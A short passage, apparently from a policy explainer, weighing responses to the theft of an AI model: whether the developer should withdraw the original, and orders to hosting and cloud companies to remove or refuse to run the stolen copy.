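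An order to withdraw the original could do some harm. It would cut off customers who already use the model through the developer's monitored API, but leave the thieves with a copy that nobody monitors. Security teams might also lose a tool for finding the flaws that attackers can find with the stolen copy. A pause makes more sense for an unreleased model that is much stronger than the stolen one, or while the developer fixes the weakness that let the thieves in.

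Orders to other companies are more useful. Hosting sites can remove the files, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model for customers they catch using it. The largest models need many expensive chips, so such a refusal could hinder a gang that rents its computing power, but it would do little against a state with its own data centers.
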